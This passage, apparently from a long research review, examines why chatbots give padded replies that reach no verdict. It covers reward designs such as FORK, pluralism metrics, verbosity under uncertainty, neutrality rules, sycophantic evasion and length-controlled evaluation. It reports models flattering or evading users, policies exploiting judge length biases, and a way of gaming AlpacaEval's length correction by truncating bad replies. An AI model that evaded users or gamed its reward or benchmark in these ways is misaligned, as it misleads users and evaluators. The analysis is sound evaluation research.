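Ryu and colleagues took a different approach and put precision into the reward. Their method, *FORK*, splits a reply into sentences and asks an AI judge whether each is both necessary and factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that pass. FORK then combines this with recall, which is the ordinary checklist score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

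This formula, the harmonic mean, is low whenever either part is low. Ryu and colleagues also tried a simple average, but the policy's recall then fell, offset by higher precision.

Suppose every sentence in A is necessary and correct, and so are 6 of the 20 sentences in B, one for each criterion B meets. D has 8 such sentences out of 20: the same six, plus its first and last.

| Reply | Recall | Precision | F1 |
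|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| D | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

A now ranks first, but only because B and D are padded. If B kept only its six useful sentences, it would still have no verdict, but its precision would be 1.00 and its F1 would be 0.92, far above A's. Adding the verdict would raise its F1 to 1.00. FORK therefore penalises padding heavily and a missing verdict only lightly.

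The judge identifies unnecessary sentences by matching sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally. If three sentences deal with mining, each gets a third. The judge then sets a threshold, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. In a check on 40 replies, Ryu and colleagues could delete about 40% of the sentences, starting with those FORK marked as unnecessary, with almost no loss of recall.

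They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare its replies with the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Win rate over the untrained model | Recall | Precision | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 |
| Ordinary checklist | 3.1% | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 |
| Checklist plus two general criteria | 4.3% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 |
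| AI judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 |

The improvement carried over to HealthBench, where the win rate was 74.1% with FORK and 7.1% with the ordinary checklist. The best of the other checklist rewards tested, which adds new criteria during training, reached only 10.6% on RubricHub and 22.1% on HealthBench. On science questions, a version of FORK that gave recall slightly more weight won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for the ordinary checklist.

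The judge was given the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. They explicitly asked for conciseness, so a reward that shortens replies had an advantage. With differently worded instructions, FORK still won 84.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. The overall preference reward had nearly as high a win rate as FORK, which suggests that much of the gain comes from judging the reply as a whole. FORK's clearer advantage over that reward is that it reduced coverage less.

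It barely helped to add two general criteria to the ordinary checklist, one requiring every part of the reply to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Yet in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single added criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. That criterion weighed between a fifth and a half as much as the entire original checklist, which may explain the larger gain, since a policy could not easily make up for failing it.

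FORK also depends on the checklist and the judge. If the checklist includes mining, a sentence about mining counts as necessary, even for a user who wanted only the verdict. Necessity is also hard to judge. The judge that Ryu and colleagues chose for training correlated at only 0.53 with stronger models on whether sentences were necessary, compared with 0.70 on factual correctness.

### Counting political perspectives

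The checklist experiments above covered medicine, science, dialogue and writing, not political disputes. For those, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, developed a measure of coverage called the OvertonScore. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society regards as reasonable at a given time. For each question, the score is

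viewpoints represented in the reply / all distinct viewpoints

The researchers asked 1,208 Americans about 60 questions on politics and values. Participants wrote their views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions, and counted a viewpoint as represented if its group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

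Gun control, for example, had six viewpoints. A reply that represented only the demand for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 across all questions.

Stray and colleagues object that this score always improves when a reply adds another perspective, although longer replies are harder to read and one group's view may put off another group. In practice the ratings might reflect some of this, since people could feel less well represented when their opponents' case takes up half the reply. But the formula doesn't penalise length, and a conclusion raises the score only through the ratings of people who already hold it.

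*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with what it calls validity, the share of the perspectives in a reply that people actually hold. This is precision applied to viewpoints. Rewarding validity would discourage a model from inventing positions to fill out a list, but not from leaving out a conclusion.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models directly on coverage of perspectives. The prompts described social situations that raise questions of value, and the reward depended mainly on how many reference perspectives a reply matched. A smaller part of the reward favoured replies whose perspectives were distinct from one another. Reply length levelled off when this part was included. When the researchers removed it, replies kept getting longer, but coverage did not improve.

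They then tested the models on political questions. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.363 on a version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, while the original model scored 0.265 when prompted for several perspectives. The score doesn't measure whether a reply reaches a conclusion, and replies about disputed values often shouldn't reach one. A harder test would be to ask the trained model factual questions, such as the nuclear one, and see whether it lists perspectives there too.

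## What else makes models give long answers without a verdict?

A model may give reply B to the nuclear question for reasons other than a biased reward. It may lack reliable information about which source is safer. Its developer may have trained it to stay neutral on energy policy. Or it may be avoiding disagreement with a user who has just praised coal. All of these could produce much the same text, so a padded non-answer is weak evidence of bias in the reward model until someone has ruled out the other causes.

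### Padding when the model doesn't know

People often give wordy, indirect answers when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang looked for similar behaviour in language models in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) and called it *verbosity compensation*. A model shows it when it is asked to be concise but writes a reply that could be shortened without losing information.

The researchers gave 14 models five sets of questions, all with correct answers of no more than three words. Three sets required finding facts in long texts, including research papers and whole books. In the fourth, the answer was in the middle of 30 documents. The fifth came from MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, with the multiple-choice options turned into hints. The models had to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. The researchers counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

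Every model gave verbose replies on every set. Llama 3 70B did so least often, at 13.6% on average. The table gives the rates for six other models.

| Model | Average | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.2% | 9.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5% | 13.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 15.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 17.2% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.7% | 22.4% | 52.2% |
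| Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 41.4% | 63.8% |

(Zhang and colleagues give Mistral's average as 74.2%, but their figures for the five sets average 53.6%.)

The verbose replies were also less accurate. The researchers scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained, and concise replies scored 12 points higher on average. The gap was 20 points for the questions about research papers and between 9 and 13 for the other sets. Concise replies scored higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. A longer reply has more chances to include the right words, so this measure probably understates the difference.

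Zhang and colleagues then measured uncertainty in four of the models. For open models, they used the probabilities each model assigned to its own words, and for a closed one, the variation among repeated replies. In all four, longer replies came with more uncertainty. The researchers suggest a mechanism that doesn't require a reward for length. A confident model gives most of its probability to the first token of the answer, while an uncertain one spreads its probability more evenly and may pick a safe opening such as "Average". The sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspecting individual examples.

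The correlation doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the extra words, because hard questions might make replies both longer and less accurate for some other reason. One of the study's experiments partly tests this. Whenever the first model's reply was verbose, the question went to a second, stronger model. If the question alone were responsible, the second model should usually have been verbose too. The published rates imply that GPT-4o was verbose on about 30% of the questions that Mistral had answered verbosely, hardly more than its usual 29%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was verbose on 32% of the questions it took over from Gemma, compared with its usual 18%. So shared difficulty explains some of the verbosity, but much of it depends on the particular model, as we would expect if the model's own uncertainty triggered it.

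Uncertainty and reward could also work together, if a wrong verdict lowers the reward more than a missing one. Uncertainty would then determine when the model gives a long answer without a verdict, and the reward would be why it responds to uncertainty that way. Zhang and colleagues would have had to test the same models before and after preference training to separate the two effects.

Their verbose replies are also very different from B. Asked whether the genus *Dracula* or *Pistacia* has more species, one model wrote "Pistacia has more species", which counts as verbose but gives a verdict, although a wrong one. Other examples are more like B. Asked for the size of a dataset, a model replied "It is very large", and another named three animals when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear. A smaller test with written reasoning extends the finding to somewhat longer text: replies in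 which any step exceeded ten tokens scored 11 to 25 points lower than the rest. But the study did not include 350-word replies to open questions.

### Rules about neutrality

Sometimes a model gives no verdict because its developer wanted it that way. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks for balanced replies from an objective point of view by default. A user who asks whether a country should build nuclear plants should therefore get the main arguments on each side, and the lack of a verdict in that reply is not a fault.

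For questions with no moral ambiguity and no valid opposing view, OpenAI asks for "straightforward, unambiguous answers without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". One of its examples is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved reply is "Yes, of course they should!", and the rejected one starts by calling this a complex question with many differing perspectives. Another rejected reply contains the phrase "there are many factors to consider", which is almost the same as B's last line.

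A third example is a padded non-answer on a politically sensitive subject. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and one rejected reply has three paragraphs on the square's cultural importance, the founding of the People's Republic and the large gatherings held there, without mentioning the massacre of 1989. OpenAI comments that this evades the point of the question. Elsewhere in the document, it says that deliberately withholding information is a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding.

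By these rules, the nuclear question calls for A or D, because the user asked about a measurable quantity. But nuclear power is a contested political subject, and a model that goes by the subject instead of the question might wrongly apply the otherwise reasonable rule for balance. It would then write B even if its reward model had no bias towards length.

The Model Spec is evidence of what OpenAI intends, but the company acknowledges in it that its released models don't yet fully follow the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do. None of the listed changes mentions neutrality. OpenAI probably doesn't want padding either, since the notes for 2026 announce updates that it said put the most important information first more reliably, cut needless caveats, and produced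 fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies. It published no measurements with these claims.

A company's tests matter as well as its rules, because developers tend to improve what they measure. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that OpenAI's evaluation of political bias checks replies for personal political opinions, amplification of a user's emotional language and coverage of only one side. B has none of these faults, but a careless judge might mark A down for one-sided coverage because A gives only the reasons for its verdict.

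Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations for relying on prompts that are synthetic or come from a narrow group of users. Their alternative, built with journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals, sorts prompts by type before judging neutrality. A reply should be balanced when the question is about values, but should correct the premise when the question has a loaded one. This is a better design for catching padded non-answers, because the same even-handed reply can pass on one question and fail on another. The full decision procedure is proprietary, though, so outsiders can't check whether a missing verdict counts against a reply to a factual question. Four models from 2026 passed the neutrality test on 70% to 83% of prompts, but the pass rates don't show how many failures took a side and how many dodged the question.

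NewsBench also tests factual accuracy, and its method favours vague replies. It checks only claims that are specific enough to verify, and human raters mark a claim false only when the evidence clearly contradicts it. A reply fails if it contains even one false claim. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 17 checkable claims per reply, and although only about 4% of them were false, 41% of its replies failed. A developer who trained a model to pass this test could raise the pass rate by making it write fewer or vaguer claims, without improving its knowledge.

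### Avoiding disagreement with the user

Some non-answers may be a polite way to avoid contradicting the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an evasive form of sycophancy, in which the model doesn't endorse the user's view but avoids judging it.

The researchers took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. They first asked seven models to comment on each post, telling them that an unnamed third person had written it. They worded this request in five ways and took the majority judgement. They then sent each model the same post as an ordinary message from a user. GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of every reply, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample.

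In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When the prompt referred to the juror as "the narrator", a model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the juror was the user, the model wrote that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the prompt added that the user had been feeling sad lately, the model wrote that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

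Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28% of its critical judgements when it addressed the user directly, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46%. The models rarely switched to a harsher judgement. The percentages mix evasion with approval, though, because the researchers used only two labels for the conflicts and counted a reply that didn't judge the user as favourable.

The opinion posts are more informative because replies that took no stance had a separate label. GPT-5 took no stance in 24% of the cases where it had partly agreed with the supposed third person and in 18% of those where it had disagreed. Llama more often moved towards the user's view, from disagreement to partial agreement or from partial to full agreement.

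Telling the models about the user's mood made some of them much more evasive. When the user was described as angry, GPT-4o switched from disagreement to no stance 63 percentage points more often than when no mood was mentioned. That is only about 24 replies, because it had disagreed with about 38 of the opinions to begin with. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 22 to 45 points under nearly all the moods, while Claude's stance on opinions barely changed. Negative moods usually had the largest effects, but in the conflict posts even a joyful user received fewer critical judgements, so protecting vulnerable users can't be the whole explanation. Mentioning feelings may lead the model to treat the message as a conversation about feelings.

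Li and colleagues read the replies that took no stance and found that they avoided one in several ways. Some restated the opinion in other words and added that "it's a complex issue" or that "there are many perspectives", which the researchers noticed most in Gemini's replies. Others responded only to the least contentious part of the post. DeepSeek-V3 often turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 asked open-ended questions that moved the conversation elsewhere. The replies that restated the opinion could pass for short versions of B. But the researchers didn't measure length, so the study is evidence that models avoid giving verdicts, not that they pad their replies.

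The study's design also allows another explanation, because the third-person prompts explicitly asked for the model's thoughts while the user's version contained only the post. A model may reasonably offer less judgement when it isn't asked for any. Adding the same request to both versions would make the comparison cleaner. The models also avoided taking a stance in some of the third-person cases, from 4% of opinions for Claude to 19% for GPT-4o. Sycophancy is a poor explanation for those cases, since the post's author wasn't in the conversation to be offended.

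Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a related tendency when they had 20 models choose one of two questions and then answer it. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means that a model would choose that kind of question only about 14% of the time if the two were otherwise alike. All 20 models also tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgements, both of which call for a verdict. But they often chose troubleshooting questions, which also call for a definite answer. The experiment measured which questions the models chose, not what their answers left out, and a chatbot in ordinary use can't choose between questions.

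Sycophancy may also come from the reward, since people in *PRISM-X* rated sycophantic replies higher. That would still be a different bias from one towards length or coverage, and it would need a different remedy. If a developer removed the length bias, the model would still give evasive answers, but shorter ones.

### Tests that separate the causes

Small changes to the nuclear question would help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a model regularly answers it with B.

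| If the cause is | Change the prompt by | The verdict should |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Supplying both death rates | Return |
| A neutrality rule | Asking whether flying is safer than driving, per kilometre | Return |
| Avoiding disagreement | Adding that the user thinks nuclear is safer | Return |
| A reward that favours B over D | Making any of these changes | Usually stay missing |

The test needs a second version in which the user thinks coal is safer. A model that avoids disagreement would probably give the verdict to the first user and withhold it from the second. A general bias towards length or coverage would lead to padding in both cases. OpenAI's rules also require the facts in a reply to an objective question to stay the same whatever view the user states, so the test also checks whether a model follows that requirement.

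Uncertainty is even simpler to test. Researchers could ask the model 20 times for a one-word answer to which source is safer. If it replies "nuclear" every time but writes B when it has more room, uncertainty doesn't explain B. If uncertainty does cause non-answers, then over many questions they should be more common where the one-word replies vary.

The comparison with flying is harder to interpret. People approve of balanced replies to political questions, so a reward model trained on their ratings could favour balance on those topics even if the company had no neutrality rule. A developer would have to train two copies of the model on the same ratings, one with the rule and one without it, to separate the rule's effect from that of the raters' preferences.

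Prompts alone can't show where a habit came from, because training can teach a model to be evasive only with certain users or on certain topics. Best-of-N selection tests the reward model more directly. Researchers could draw 16 replies to each version of the question from the model before preference training, and see whether the reward model picks non-answers more often than chance. If it picks them more often only when the user favours coal, it has learned to avoid disagreement. If it does so in every version, it favours non-answers in general. If it never does so but the finished model still writes B, the cause must be another part of the training or the instructions the model receives.

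## What does length-controlled evaluation show, and what does it miss?

Developers often evaluate a chatbot by having people or an AI judge compare its replies with another model's. If the judge favours length, padding raises the model's score. Since 2024, evaluators have corrected for this by estimating how much length contributes to a model's wins and removing that contribution. The correction can move A, the short answer on nuclear power, ahead of B, the padded non-answer. But it can't distinguish B from D, which is just as long but gives the verdict, so detecting non-answers requires a different measure.

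### How AlpacaEval removes the effect of length

The name AlpacaEval refers both to the human comparisons described earlier and to an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's reply with a baseline reply, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown similar biases on their data. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

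Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the judge's choices with a logistic regression:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. The instruction term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

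φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so each further stretch of padding counts for less. If φ is 1, a reply that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gains 0.76, and one that is three standard deviations longer gains only 0.995.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each instruction using data from all the models. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard would not change the old scores. To get the corrected score, they set the length term to zero, computed the win probability for every instruction and averaged the results. Suppose two models are equally strong, φ is 1 and one model's reply to a prompt is one standard deviation longer. That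 model's chance of winning is sigmoid(0.76), or 68%, before the correction and 50% with the length term at zero.

To test the correction, the researchers told several models either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell gives the win rate before and after the correction.

| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction on length | Told to give detail |
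|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

Before the length correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points, compared with about 10 points afterwards. The instruction had almost no effect on Mixtral's corrected win rate, but the older GPT-4 still scored 12 points higher with verbose replies than with concise ones. Either the regression missed part of the judge's bias, or the verbose replies had more content that deserved credit. This experiment can't be used to separate the two explanations, because asking for more detail changes the content as well as the length.

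The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were among the shorter ones, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer replies.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena's as a check against human opinion. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the AI judge's length bias was larger than the Arena voters', but the corrected ranking may still favour length because those voters prefer longer replies too.

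### Exploiting the correction

A correction for length can itself be gamed. A developer could cut a model's bad replies down to a few characters and leave its best replies at about the baseline's length. The model would then lose whenever its replies were short, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's replies, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then penalised large values of φ, so that the model term would account for poor performance first. This reduced the length-controlled rate for the manipulated replies to 12.2% and hardly affected models whose replies had not been manipulated.

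A simpler method, the *length-balanced win rate*, was much easier to exploit. It gives equal weight to the average win rate on prompts where the model's reply is longer than the baseline's and the average on prompts where it is shorter. The same manipulation raised this score by 40.8 points, because a few good replies can make up a whole group.

The regression may also correct too little. It estimates φ from whether the model wins more often on prompts where its reply is unusually long compared with the baseline's. If a model padded every reply by about the same amount, this length difference would vary little between prompts. Much of the advantage from padding could then end up in the model term, which the correction does not remove.

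### Style control in Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval's results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models and the judge date from 2023 and 2024. The method lives on in Chatbot Arena, which has since changed its name to Arena. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds the same kind of term to the Bradley-Terry model behind the site's rankings. It covers four features: the number of tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between the two replies, rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable:

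(feature of reply 1 − feature of reply 2) / (feature of reply 1 + feature of reply 2)

By this measure, replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. A and B, at 60 and 350 words, differ by about 0.71.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
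| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If one unit is a standard deviation, as seems likely, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of votes. Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from their appearing in longer replies. The AI judges in Soumik's experiment reacted more strongly to formatting than to length, so an evaluator can't use a correction fitted to human votes on an AI judge.

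The table shows the effect on five models' overall ranks.

| Model | No correction | Length only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Four of these models had tied for sixth place, and the correction spread them over 14 ranks. The changes were similar on difficult prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. Some models evidently ranked where they did largely because of style.

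In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to classify each conversation's tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. B might lose some votes because its tone is neutral, but a neutral version of D would lose them too.

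Style control is still in use. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes in August 2025 that the new ranking for search models would use the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, which implies that style control was already the default for chat. The data behind the style-controlled text ranking was still receiving updates in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, Hugging Face user andreferretti reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had joined the leaderboard in May 2026, was missing, and someone then added it.

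In the same month, Arena added two more terms to the regression for votes it collects during ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' preference for the reply on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when a model by the same company wrote the earlier replies. Other leaderboards also use this method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

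### Removing deserved credit

Longer replies can be better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make a reply both longer and better. The Arena analysis is based on votes, not the reasons for them, so it can't separate voters who liked the explanation from those who liked the length.

The AlpacaEval correction has the same problem. In Dubois and colleagues' causal model, length is a *mediator*, a step on the path from the model to the judge's preference. Setting the length difference to zero closes that whole path, including the part that runs through useful content. They openly assume that the user wants to compare the models as if their replies were equally long. This comparison is a little odd for A and D, because a 60-word version of D would have to leave out most of what distinguishes it from A. A reader who wanted to know about mining and waste might prefer D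 for good reasons, and the correction would count part of that preference as bias.

Arena voters may mostly reward what the extra words contain, as the lengthened replies in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggested. If so, much of the 0.249 coefficient isn't bias, and style control penalises longer replies too heavily. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly, which could give evaluators a better figure for how much to subtract.

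Correcting for length also doesn't fix a judge's other faults, such as failing to check facts. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. Feuer (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction following. *Style Over Substance* proposes scoring qualities such as accuracy separately, instead of asking for one overall preference. This made AI judges considerably better, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

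A correction that works on a fixed set of replies can also miss new behaviours the policy develops in training, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

### Why B and D get the same correction

Every term in these corrections depends on a difference between the two replies. B and D have the same number of words and the same formatting, so each difference is zero and the correction doesn't change the preference. If the judge's original preference didn't account for the missing verdict, the corrected one won't either.

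Length control can still help A against B. In the earlier scoring example, B led only because of its length bonus, and without the bonus A wins 73% of comparisons. But this works only if the judge scored B lower than A for quality. If the judge scored them equally, removing the bonus would produce a tie.

LMSYS mentions that a style feature could be anything, including words associated with refusals or a property that another model extracts from the text. An evaluator could therefore add a feature for whether a reply gives a verdict, set to 1 if only the first reply does, −1 if only the second does and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient would estimate how much voters value a verdict when length and formatting are equal. This would approximate the direct comparison of B with D without requiring new votes.

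However, the evaluator should not adjust the ranking for whether a reply gives a verdict. Controlling for length estimates how a model would do if its replies were no longer than its rival's. The same adjustment for verdicts would treat both replies as if they gave one, so a model would not be penalised for leaving it out.

### Labels for political answers

To use such a feature, evaluators need a reliable way to recognise a verdict. The nearest existing work concerns politicians. According to research that Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, cite, politicians answer only 39% to 46% of the questions in televised interviews explicitly, compared with 70% to 89% for other people. Thomas and colleagues organised a competition, CLARITY, to build classifiers that detect this. Each classifier reads a question and an answer and chooses one of three labels:

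- *Clear reply*: the answer explicitly provides the requested information.
- *Ambivalent*: the speaker responds, but the answer is indirect, general or partial, or shifts to something else.
- *Clear non-reply*: the speaker openly declines, claims not to know or asks for clarification.

Applied to the nuclear question, the labels make the distinction that length control can't.

| Reply | Words | Label |
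|---|---|---|
| A (short answer) | 60 | Clear reply |
| B (padded non-answer) | 350 | Ambivalent |
| C (open refusal) | 20 | Clear non-reply |
| D (B with A's verdict) | 350 | Clear reply |

The training data comes from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Since interviewers often ask several things at once, ChatGPT split the questions and answers into about 3,450 pairs. Three trained annotators, supervised by a political scientist, then checked and labelled the pairs. On a shared sample, they almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (a kappa of 0.97). They had more trouble telling ambivalent replies, the category B belongs to, from clear replies (0.71) and from clear non-replies (0.65).

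A second set of labels divides the three categories into nine. *Explicit* is the only kind of clear reply. The ambivalent kinds include *general* (the answer isn't specific enough), *implicit* (the listener has to infer the answer) and *dodging* (the answer ignores the question). B would probably count as general.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

The competition scored classifiers by macro-F1, which calculates the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each label, as FORK does, and then averages across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On 237 new pairs, the best system scored 0.89 with three labels and 0.68 with nine. The next two systems scored 0.85 with three labels. The best system first used a language model to identify the specific kind of evasion, then converted that to one of the three labels.

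These scores are somewhat generous, because two annotators labelled each new pair and a classifier was counted correct if it matched either one. The progress is also smaller than it first seemed, because the baseline rose. Thomas and colleagues gave it as 0.68 for the three labels, but Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that the organisers later revised it to 0.82.

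Most errors involve the ambivalent label. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes one of the systems that scored 0.85, and analyses a version with a different language model on 308 development pairs.

| Correct label | Classified as clear reply | As ambivalent | As clear non-reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | 56 | 22 | 1 |
| Ambivalent | 42 | 158 | 6 |
| Clear non-reply | 1 | 4 | 18 |

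More than half of the 76 errors were ambivalent answers that the classifier accepted as clear. Of the 99 answers it called clear, 43 were not. Tran and Dinh found the same weakness in their own system, which labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit. They suggest that their model often classed an answer as direct just because it was on topic. The AI judges that mark checklists make a similar mistake when they accept anything on the right topic, and B stays on topic throughout.

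The opposite error affects honest answers with hedges. In *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Syed and Pedersen (2026) trained a much smaller classifier that scored 0.76. On the new pairs, 36 of its 55 errors were confusions between clear and ambivalent replies. It tended to label direct answers as ambivalent when they contained tentative wording such as "I believe", and it accepted some ambivalent answers as clear because they included a concrete claim. Rewarding a policy for satisfying this classifier might therefore teach the policy to drop its hedges, or to add a firm statement to a reply that still doesn't answer the question.

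Kawada's system reduces both kinds of error by having the language model check the labels it is less confident about. If it labelled a reply clear, the model checks whether reasonable readers could disagree about what the speaker said. If it labelled the reply ambivalent, it checks whether the first substantive sentence answers the question, ignoring any preamble and later digressions. Together, the two checks raised macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.73 on the development pairs.

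The second check would detect the verdict in D, which comes first, but could miss one that comes halfway through, as in the medical reply that took more than 2,000 characters to advise calling 911. Whether that is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, since a reader in a hurry may find a verdict in the middle of a long reply nearly as bad as none.

### From presidents to chatbots

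None of these studies tested the classifiers on chatbot replies. Unlike interview answers, chatbot replies are written, often have headings and lists, and may run to hundreds of words about a single question. An evaluator would therefore have to label a sample of them by hand and measure the error rates again.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can give a misleading picture of how common non-answers are. In Kawada's table, the classifier recognised 77% of ambivalent answers but also gave that label to 28% of clear ones. Suppose the rates were the same for a chatbot, and that a share p of its replies were ambivalent and the rest clear. The classifier would then flag

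0.77p + 0.28(1 − p)

of the replies. If 10% were really ambivalent, it would flag 33%, and fewer than a quarter of those would be real cases. If training raised the true share to 30%, the flagged share would rise only to 43%, so the evaluator would see half of the increase. Solving the formula for p corrects both problems, as long as the error rates stay the same. They might not, because training that adds lists and removes hedges could also change how often the classifier is wrong.

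In Li and colleagues' study of sycophancy, GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of chatbot replies, which is some evidence that AI models can apply such labels. But those replies were reactions to opinions on Reddit, and taking a stance is easier to define there than answering a question.

The labels also don't distinguish faulty non-answers from appropriate ones. A balanced reply about whether a country should build nuclear plants would probably be labelled ambivalent, although it may be the best reply available. "The evidence is inconclusive" is a correct answer to whether nuclear is safer than wind, but a classifier could treat it as a claim of ignorance and label it a clear non-reply. A reply that coal is safer than nuclear would be labelled a clear reply even though it is wrong. To catch padded non-answers, an evaluator would need questions with known answers and would have to check both that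 each reply gives a verdict and that the verdict is correct. Otherwise a model could improve its score by guessing.

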